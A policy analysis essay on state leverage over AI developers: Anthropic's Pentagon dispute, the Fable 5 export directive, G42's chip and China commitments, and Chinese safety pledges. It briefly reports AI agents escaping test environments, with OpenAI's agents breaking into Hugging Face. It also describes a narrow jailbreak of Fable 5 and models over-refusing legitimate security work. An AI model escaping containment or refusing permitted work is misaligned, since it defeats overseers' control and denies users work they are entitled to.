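The two courts disagreed partly about the facts, and they were considering different laws. The refusals that the government stressed before Lin occurred at the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent.

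On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law.

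### What the refusal cost

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Although it had a reason to give the court a high figure, even $2 billion would be ten times the most it could have earned from the Pentagon agreement. Most of the loss therefore came from the punishment rather than from losing the Pentagon as a customer.

The theory of commitment deals mainly with penalties for breaking promises, but here the state penalised Anthropic for keeping one. In the condition p × q × S ≥ G, the penalty raises G, the gain from breaking the promise, because Anthropic could have ended the penalty by giving in. Anthropic was able to refuse because most of its customers were outside the government. A private company that sold mainly to the armed forces would probably have signed, regardless of who owned it.

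Anthropic's refusal also did not keep AI out of the uses the company objected to, since the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI the same day. The two companies apparently received different terms. OpenAI and the Pentagon described a "safety layer" in their deal, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. Still, a customer with several suppliers to choose from will tend to end up with the one that objects least.

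### Use restrictions and capability thresholds

Anthropic was defending use restrictions, which limit what a customer may do with a model. Capability thresholds concern what the model can do, whoever the customer is. The Seoul commitments are about thresholds and contain nothing specific about autonomous weapons or surveillance. A developer can therefore be firm about one type of promise and flexible about the other, as Anthropic was when it weakened its pause pledge in the same month that it defied Hegseth.

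Use restrictions are easier to defend in public than thresholds. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic to change a written contract, which gave the company a clear point at which to refuse. A developer can weaken a threshold without any such request, because it judges its own tests, and outsiders may never learn that the state had any interest in the result.

Once the customer has signed, though, use restrictions are hard to enforce. Lin found that Anthropic's military terms were "a purely contractual limit". The Pentagon's version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the system could not intervene. The company had to rely on what it happened to hear. One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that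 use.

G42's framework does not ban surveillance or autonomous weapons. If the Emirati armed forces demanded "all lawful uses" of a G42 model, the company would have little basis in the framework to refuse unless the model had crossed the framework's biological or cyber threshold. Anthropic's terms with the Pentagon also had a gap, because they allowed offensive cyber operations, one of the areas where a model's abilities might be most dangerous and where a security official might most want to use them.

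### The restriction of Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

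The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

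Anthropic distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a little information in particular circumstances, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company did not think any developer could prevent every narrow one. It relied on making attacks limited or difficult and on monitoring users so that it could stop the successful ones. It argued that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models.

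An unnamed senior official gave a different account in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities and said that it had damaged the government's trust. This suggests that officials objected to Anthropic's response as well as to the flaw itself. The two accounts are hard to judge because the official was anonymous and Anthropic was defending its main product.

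The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). They had lasted 18 days. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The quick reversal is consistent with Anthropic's view that the episode was a misunderstanding, but also with the company having fixed a real problem under pressure.

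Officials acting on security grounds had stopped a model that its developer considered safe. This is almost the reverse of the usual worry about Sheikh Tahnoon, and it supports the argument that security officials can be more cautious than companies. It also shows that an outside enforcer can impose large costs by making mistakes, or at least by acting without explaining itself. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

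However, the order was aimed at foreigners, and it would have let Americans keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to separate them from everyone else. American agencies wanted Anthropic's strongest models for themselves. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using an earlier version of Mythos in April. Tahnoon might likewise keep a G42 model from foreigners while wanting it for his own service.

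### What G42 could do in Anthropic's place

Suppose the Emirati state asked G42 for a model without its usual safeguards, and G42's managers thought this too dangerous.

| Response | Anthropic in 2026 | G42, facing the Emirati state |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Kept two restrictions and lost its Pentagon work | Tahnoon would have to turn down a request from a government he serves |
| Step aside | Offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers | Difficult for a national champion |
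| Speak publicly | Published its reasons a day before the deadline | Managers would be criticising their own chairman's side |
| Sue | Went to two courts, winning in one and losing in the other | The board that Tahnoon chairs would normally have to agree |

Tahnoon might find it easier to refuse such a request than Amodei did, since nobody would blacklist G42 for refusing. But if Tahnoon makes the request himself, the managers below him have very little power to refuse it.

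Speaking out and suing are much less realistic for G42. Emirati law makes it a crime to publish material online that is meant to damage the state's reputation, so a G42 executive who wrote what Amodei wrote in February would be taking a personal risk. Anthropic also had allies in the Washington case, where employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, retired military officers and civil liberties groups filed briefs on its side. G42's most useful ally would be Microsoft, which might prefer to object quietly.

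Because Anthropic and the US government argued their dispute as separate parties in open court, the public can now read the terms of Anthropic's military contract, Amodei's emails and the Pentagon's internal reasoning. If Tahnoon, as a government official, asked for a model from G42, which he also chairs, there might be no letter to leak and no lawsuit in which to disclose it. Outsiders would not know that G42's promise had been tested.

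A developer controlled by its country's security officials, such as G42, is vulnerable mainly to pressure from its own government and can better resist pressure from abroad. If Washington demanded that G42 change a model, the company could refuse with its government's backing and hire American lawyers to challenge an order in an American court.

### Levers short of ownership

The US government owned no part of Anthropic and appointed none of its directors, yet it cut off some of the company's customers and interrupted the sale of its best model. It could have gone further by using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do. The 1950 law lets the president make companies accept national defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. Wilful refusal is a crime, though the maximum penalties are only a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

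It is unclear whether the act would have given Hegseth what he wanted. Its regulations generally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were regular terms, and that a Claude for autonomous weapons was a product it did not make. The government would have replied that it wanted the same model with fewer contractual restrictions. The government can also use the act to promote safety. President Biden's 2023 order used it to make developers report safety tests of their largest models, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

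Early access to new models is a milder form of pressure. The Trump administration issued an executive order on it in June 2026, but leading developers were already providing some access. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before letting outsiders use it, and the government helped test Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. Early access lets officials discover a danger before hundreds of millions of people have the model, which is better for everyone than a recall. It also lets officials learn which abilities they might want for themselves and request them while the developer still needs their goodwill. The Fable 5 episode suggests that early access alone does little to settle whether the government will accept a model, since one part of the government had helped test the safeguards and another then acted against the model.

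The public could also own shares in AI companies. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a national fund that would distribute money and shares to adult citizens. He wanted to spread the wealth from AI, and shares held by millions of people would give officials little control over a model's release.

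Shares that the government keeps could matter more, but their effect would depend on the rights attached to them. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. Two months earlier it obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries no ordinary ownership stake but lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. A similar share in an AI developer might let the president veto a release, which could strengthen a pause pledge. If it also let him demand a release, he would have something close to the power that Tahnoon probably has at G42, although the company's directors could still take him to court.

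## G42's promises to Washington on chips and China

The US government has had leverage over G42, despite owning no part of it, because the company wants the most advanced AI chips, which are American. The United States restricted sales of these chips to China in 2022 and extended the rules a year later to countries including the UAE, over concerns that China could get them through intermediaries, according to Fortune (2025). Exporters then needed a Commerce Department licence to ship the chips to Abu Dhabi. To win those licences, G42 promised to cut its Chinese ties, remove Chinese equipment and protect American technology. Unlike G42's safety framework, these promises had an outside enforcer.

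### Leaving China

G42 began cutting its ties to China before it had a deal with Microsoft. One of its senior representatives told the CSIS researchers that in November 2023 the company "willingly" sold passive stakes in three Chinese technology firms, ByteDance (which created TikTok), xFusion and Honor. That word overstates how voluntary the sales were, since prominent American security officials had openly criticised G42's Chinese connections. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, was more candid when he told the Financial Times that December, "We cannot work with both sides." In February 2024 G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, told the same newspaper that it had divested all its investments in China.

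Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment followed in April 2024 and put Brad Smith on G42's board, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). To clear the way, G42 agreed to divest from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, although one representative admitted that much of it had already depreciated heavily. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. Microsoft was not a neutral witness, because it wanted the deal to succeed, but its staff were unlikely to be mistaken about whether servers had been removed.

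The investment also came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Soliman (2025), in *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington*, praised as a model for deals with other countries. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which consulted both governments while drafting it. Microsoft called it binding and said it covered responsible AI as well as security. The companies haven't published the text, so outsiders can't tell whether "responsible AI" includes anything as specific as a capability threshold. Microsoft also said it could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts, but it would have to bring the case itself, against its own business partner.

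### The fund that moved to Lunate

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment firm. G42 could truthfully say that it no longer held the assets, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, still oversaw them because he also oversees Lunate.

The CSIS researchers thought this raised serious questions about whether G42, and the UAE more widely, meant to leave China. Some of their other grounds for doubt are weaker. They noted that Lunate advertises a China and Hong Kong exchange-traded fund whose largest holding is Alibaba, but any such fund would probably hold Alibaba. They also found it peculiar that Beijing had not publicly complained about the scrapped equipment, which might point to a quiet understanding. But Beijing may have wanted to stay friendly with the UAE, with which it did $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023.

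G42's promises also left other Emirati companies free to work with Huawei. The state-owned telecoms group e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 that covered its data centres. The group also held 40% of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 held the other 60%.

If Washington wanted to keep American technology out of Chinese hands, the transfer to Lunate matters little, because a passive stake in ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to G42's chips. Removing Huawei's equipment did more to serve that aim than selling shares. But the transfer defeated any aim of ending Tahnoon's financial interest in Chinese technology.

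It is a more worrying precedent for the safety framework, which binds only G42. If G42's tests showed that it had to stop developing a model, Tahnoon could have the company comply, then move the model's weights and the engineers to another firm he oversees that has made no safety commitments.

### What Washington held back

The first reward for G42's concessions was limited. In late 2024 the Biden administration reportedly licensed Nvidia H100 chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE. G42 wanted chips of its own, and in 2025 it discussed getting 100,000 a year.

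For months, G42 received none of the chips. American officials held up sales to Tahnoon's company because they feared China would gain access, according to a Wall Street Journal story retold by Middle East Eye. In October 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, a G42 spokesperson said the company had built its security measures "to meet and exceed license conditions".

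The department finally approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 in November 2025. It attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), and only a first batch had arrived by July 2026.

G42's concessions are the best evidence so far that outside pressure can change the behavior of a developer controlled by a security official. Tahnoon's authority at home did not get him American chips, and China could not supply comparable ones at scale. The possible loss, S in the condition p × q × S ≥ G, was therefore large, and G42 gave up Chinese equipment and business relationships to avoid it.

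But Washington also used the licences to secure investment. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges. A developer in that position can meet every security requirement and still wait, or can hope that enough investment will make up for a gap in its security. The threat of withholding licences therefore gives it less reason to keep its safety or security promises than a penalty imposed only for breaking them would.

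### The Assurance Compute Framework

In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" an Assurance Compute Framework, a system for tracking the American chips in its data centres. It would have three main parts:

- Location checks would verify where each regulated chip is and who physically controls it.
- Continuous monitoring would show how G42 had deployed the chips and whether each use was authorised.
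- Cryptographic records would track how much computing took place, down to individual tokens, and where the workload came from.

Location checks would detect chips being shipped to China, but not a Chinese company renting them over the internet, because the chips would never move. The other two parts are meant to deal with remote rental. G42 would combine the information into what it calls a common operating picture, and it would run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of data-centre controls that includes staff screening, restricted access and continuous logging.

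G42 would run all of this itself. Its announcement mentions "structured engagement channels" with regulators, but doesn't say whether American officials would see live data, choose what to inspect or visit unannounced. It also doesn't say what would happen after a breach. If the Commerce Department learned of one, it could refuse further chips or bring a case under export law.

It is unclear how much of the system exists. A State Department statement in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) described the Regulated Technology Environment as operational in April, but said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. G42's earlier release on the US approval of its chips, carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, had said that the licensing "builds on a common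 operating picture", though perhaps in a looser sense.

The system could still be stricter than normal practice, because if the token-level tracking works, G42 would know more about how its customers use its chips than most cloud companies do. The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre and found nothing to contradict the claim that its security matched ordinary American commercial standards, but doubted those standards would be enough against state-backed thieves as AI improves.

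### The July 2026 upgrade

Five months after the announcement, Washington removed the licence requirement that had made G42 so accommodating. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the new rule, which took effect on 10 July. G42, its subsidiary Core42 and UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can now receive advanced chips without a licence. The rule also moves the UAE into a favoured group of countries that includes NATO members. Freifeld (2026) pointed out in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in the group outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate export controls.

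BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, explained the decision to ease controls in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Its reasons included the UAE's support for the American campaign against Iran, its commitment to preventing the diversion of technology, and a framework under which the UAE will match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States. BIS did not cite the safety of the models that G42 might train.

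Critics and supporters disagree about how much protection is left. Just Security argued that G42 could now buy chips without the earlier security conditions, and that limits on remote access from China had lapsed because they were part of the licences. It saw no new security commitments from the UAE in return. But the law firm Morgan Lewis stressed in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that unlisted companies still need licences and that rules on prohibited uses and users still apply to everyone. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the change would strengthen AI security and disputed "inaccurate" commentary.

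Helping China get the chips is still illegal, but American officials no longer review each sale to G42 before export, which was their best chance to ask questions and attach conditions. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would be no more room for debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited a Politico report that the administration had overruled Commerce staff who advised against the change. The Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) complained in a letter that the department had produced no evidence that the risk of diversion had been reduced.

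Washington did keep one strong source of leverage, because G42's permission expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. This is a good design, since an official who wants to be strict can let the permission lapse, which is less unpleasant than revoking it. Under the rule, G42 and Core42 are expected by that date either to "become U.S. companies", a phrase the rule doesn't define, or to apply for permission to continue.

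The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, also described a plan for mostly American ownership. A sale could give American shareholders and courts more influence over G42. But if Tahnoon stayed on as chairman, G42 would still be a dual-hatted developer, so the buyers' right to remove him would matter more than the size of their stake.

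The deadline will also put less pressure on G42 if the company has stocked up on chips by then. The UAE government's permission has no expiry date, but it doesn't extend to contractors or state-owned corporations, so G42 couldn't use it to buy chips as a supplier to the armed forces. The armed forces could still buy chips for themselves, so a cutoff for G42 would matter less to its chairman, whose other job is national security.

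### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 the UAE and nine other governments, including those of the United States, Britain, India and Japan, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) says it aims to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The signatories belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. They agreed to treat protecting those supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

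The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Before the signing, Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* noted criticism that the initiative was non-binding and unfocused. Missing chips might be easier to notice if more governments share information, but the declaration adds no known penalty for losing them. The UAE government also joins as one of the governments guarding the chips, although its national security adviser chairs one of the companies that most need watching.

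### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Licensing gives Washington little leverage over a company that can win over the people who issue the licences. *American National Security For Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority staff, argues that this may have happened. The report relies heavily on press coverage, especially from the Wall Street Journal.

According to the minority report, Tahnoon signed a deal to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Aryam Investment 1, an investment vehicle linked to him, reportedly paid $500 million. At least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front, and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. Peng Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's chief lawyer, then joined World Liberty's board.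 G42 had named Edelman to the committee that oversees its frontier safety framework.

In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX, the investment firm that Tahnoon heads, would invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar, and its issuer can earn interest on the money backing it. The minority report cites a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, and the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that.

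Soon after news of the stake broke, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a statement on Trump's behalf, which said he had no conflict of interest because his children run the trust that holds his assets. No reply from World Liberty or the UAE government to the minority report has surfaced. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* comes closest to an Emirati answer. It presents the July upgrade as formal recognition that the UAE is one of America's most trusted technology partners, but does not address the stake.

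The minority report lists ten American decisions since March 2025 that benefited the UAE or its companies, including the approval of G42's 35,000 chips. It says they raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme, but does not prove that one existed. Some of the decisions were broad, such as a faster review process for foreign investors. The Biden administration had approved chips for Microsoft's facility before Trump took office, and the Trump administration kept G42 waiting for most of 2025, after the reported purchase. The Iran war and the promised investments also gave the Trump administration ordinary reasons to favour the UAE.

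Still, the arrangement weakens deterrence even if it changed no decision. If G42 expects leniency, it will lower its own estimate of q, the chance of punishment after someone detects a breach. Officials below the president might also hesitate to recommend a penalty that would hurt his family's business partner. The July decision, in which the administration reportedly overruled its own staff, would not have discouraged G42 from expecting leniency.

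### Could chip licences enforce capability thresholds?

CSIS researchers suggested that export conditions could secure commitments to "the responsible development and deployment of AI" as well as better cybersecurity. The Commerce Department could try this in April 2027 by making any extension depend on G42 following its safety framework. G42's promises to Washington on chips and China currently look quite different from its safety commitments.

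| | China and chips | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cost so far | Chinese stakes given up; up to $2 billion of hardware scrapped | New committees and procedures |
| Outsiders who can check | Microsoft staff and American officials, to some extent | Reviewers that G42 chooses |
| What G42 could lose | Advanced chips | Mainly its reputation |
| A way round | Move assets to another firm that Tahnoon oversees | Amend the framework or grant an exception |

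Chip monitoring would help with one part of the job, which is noticing that G42 is training a very large model. Suppose each of the 35,000 Blackwell chips does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak speed. Together they would do 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the time they would need to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 33 days.

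A training run that used all of these chips for a month should be easy to see in G42's records. An official who saw it would know that G42 might soon have a frontier model, and could ask for test results before the company went further.

The same records would show very little about whether the model was dangerous. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether a model is learning Arabic grammar or how to break into power stations. G42 could also download a capable open model and tune it for hacking with a small fraction of the computing needed to train one from scratch, and that work would hardly stand out among its customers' ordinary jobs. So the Commerce Department would need results from dangerous-capability tests, and evaluators who could repeat some of those tests on the model. Its export control officer in the UAE is there to monitor trade in sensitive goods, which takes different skills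 from testing models.

American export law already restricts some uses of technology, such as exports that the seller knows will help someone make biological weapons. G42's biological threshold instead concerns what a stranger could do with its model, regardless of what a buyer intends. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have come closer to that by controlling the weights of some very powerful models, including ones trained abroad on American chips. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, and a senior official told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace it.

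The department can act on a model's abilities when it wants to, as it did with its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 four weeks before it relaxed the rules for G42. The Fable 5 order also shows why any condition on G42 would need published criteria and a way to appeal, so that the company knew what it had to do to keep its chips. Penalties would also have to grow with the offence, as Stigler argued, because G42 would know that officials would probably never cut it off completely over a minor breach.

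A condition would also have to cover transfers to Tahnoon's other companies and to the Emirati state. Otherwise G42 could comply by moving a model to another of his companies, as it did with its Chinese investments. Washington would have reasons not to insist on this. It would want to stop a model that could help terrorists make a virus, but a cyber model held by the Emirati armed forces might be useful against Iran, and the US and Emirati militaries have already set up a joint task force to adopt AI faster.

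## Chinese developers under party and state direction

China's government can inspect, restrict or shut down any AI developer in the country, regardless of who owns it. It therefore has the power to enforce developers' safety commitments, and no security official is known to chair a Chinese developer the way Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42. But the government has its own priorities, and its power only helps if it wants to enforce the commitment in question.

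### Control without ownership

The Chinese Communist Party operates inside companies as well as directing them from outside. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three party members work, and the Company Law requires companies to support these organisations. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the managers make them. In a private company, the committee has a weaker formal role, which is mostly to see that the firm obeys the law and follows party policy. Little is publicly known about what party committees do at AI developers.

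A very small shareholding can bring a seat on the board. In 2021 a state-controlled investor bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind the Doubao AI models, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Since 1% of the votes carries almost no power, the investor presumably bought the stake to get the seat.

Registration gives the state influence over AI products. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of most generative AI services and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering them to the Chinese public. The tests largely concern speech. Under the accompanying technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and the first category of forbidden content is anything that violates "core socialist values". The rules do not cover models that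 a company never offers to the public in China, so a company could build a model for the army without following them.

Officials also influence who gets scarce computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Local governments subsidise computing for companies they want to attract, and in September 2025 the CAC reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. There is no known case of officials withholding chips because a model was unsafe.

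China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. It also requires intelligence agencies to respect people's rights. Nobody has tested in public whether the law would let the agencies demand a model's weights or a version without safeguards. But a Chinese executive who received such a demand could hardly refuse it publicly the way Dario Amodei of Anthropic did.

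These controls do not put a security official in charge of a company, as Tahnoon is at G42. If China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wanted a model, he would have to ask managers who could argue or delay, and other agencies might want something different. The CAC can also punish a developer without embarrassing its own head. But Chinese officials can give the same order to every developer in the country, while Tahnoon's authority as a chairman covers only his own companies.

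### Who owns the developers

Most well-known Chinese developers are privately owned. Founders, investors or public shareholders own most of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund, though his talks with investors suggest its ownership may be changing.

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is state-backed, and in March 2025 alone it took money from funds linked to the city governments of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, valued at $7 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. A year earlier the US Commerce Department had put Zhipu on an export blacklist for allegedly helping to modernise China's military, which the company disputed.

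Most of the state-owned developers are less prominent. China Mobile and China Telecom, for example, train language models but did not sign the Seoul commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, would count as state-owned if the authorities choose its leaders, as they usually do at such institutes. It has done more public work on frontier risks than any of the companies.

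### The December 2024 commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Only Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments. Parts of the two texts are so similar that Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one.

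| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for severe threats | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about what models can do | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Yes | No equivalent |
| Pause pledge | Yes | No equivalent |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Narrower | More comprehensive |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Appropriate safety measures |
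| Who organised it | British and South Korean governments | An industry alliance that China's industry ministry guides |

The Chinese text therefore lacks the part of the Seoul commitments that could restrict a developer most. A signatory can test a model, find that it helps novices make a virus, tell the authorities and release it anyway, without breaking a specific promise to stop. Singer suggested that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive when it wanted to show that it was embracing AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies.

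But the Chinese pledge's organisers gave it a weight that the Seoul text lacked. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced it. In 2019 and 2020, working groups in the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations and a voluntary pledge that became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So a Chinese company might sensibly treat a voluntary text as an early draft of a law.

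Evidence of follow-up is patchy, and there seems to be no public account of which of the 17 companies kept which promise. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. This gives CAICT, the body behind the pledge, a way to check some of it. Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text in Paris in February 2025 and publish frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI signed, but neither published a framework in time.

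DeepSeek received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. Then, around the start of December 2026, it published a policy on systemic risks that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Although DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, it has produced something closer to a safety framework than Zhipu, which signed them, has.

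Other private developers have also taken safety steps recently. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* for October 2026 mention a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi models. In August, Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute. These steps make it hard to argue that Chinese companies ignore severe risks, but most of the steps came almost two years after the pledge, when the models had become much more dangerous and the government was paying more attention.

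### Zhipu's models and its missing framework

Zhipu still appears to have published no safety framework. Its release of GLM-5.2, with open weights, on 16 June 2026 made it hard to justify this by arguing that its models are too far behind the leaders to count as "frontier". American testers judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and put its cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2 (CAISI, 2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

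SaferAI, which helped G42 with its framework, tested how GLM-5.2 responds to dangerous requests. The model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Refusing everything can also obstruct legitimate security work. After OpenAI's agents escaped in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models would not help. Still, anyone can download GLM-5.2, and a model that never refuses lacks the kind of safeguard that developers are supposed to rely on under the Seoul text when a model is dangerous.

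Zhipu was more careful with the next version. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

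The delay was a small sacrifice for safety, which is more than many signatories can show, but it fell well short of a pause pledge. Zhipu had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise on cyber tasks, so it wanted the dangerous ability. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reports that Zhipu admitted it cannot control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public. Any filter it added during those two weeks would therefore restrain only the people who chose to leave it on. The delay mainly gave defenders a head start, and Zhipu said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws for them to fix.

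Because Zhipu has never published a capability threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether GLM-5.3 crossed one, or whether two weeks was long enough. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu made the improvement by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Chip monitoring could easily miss that kind of work.

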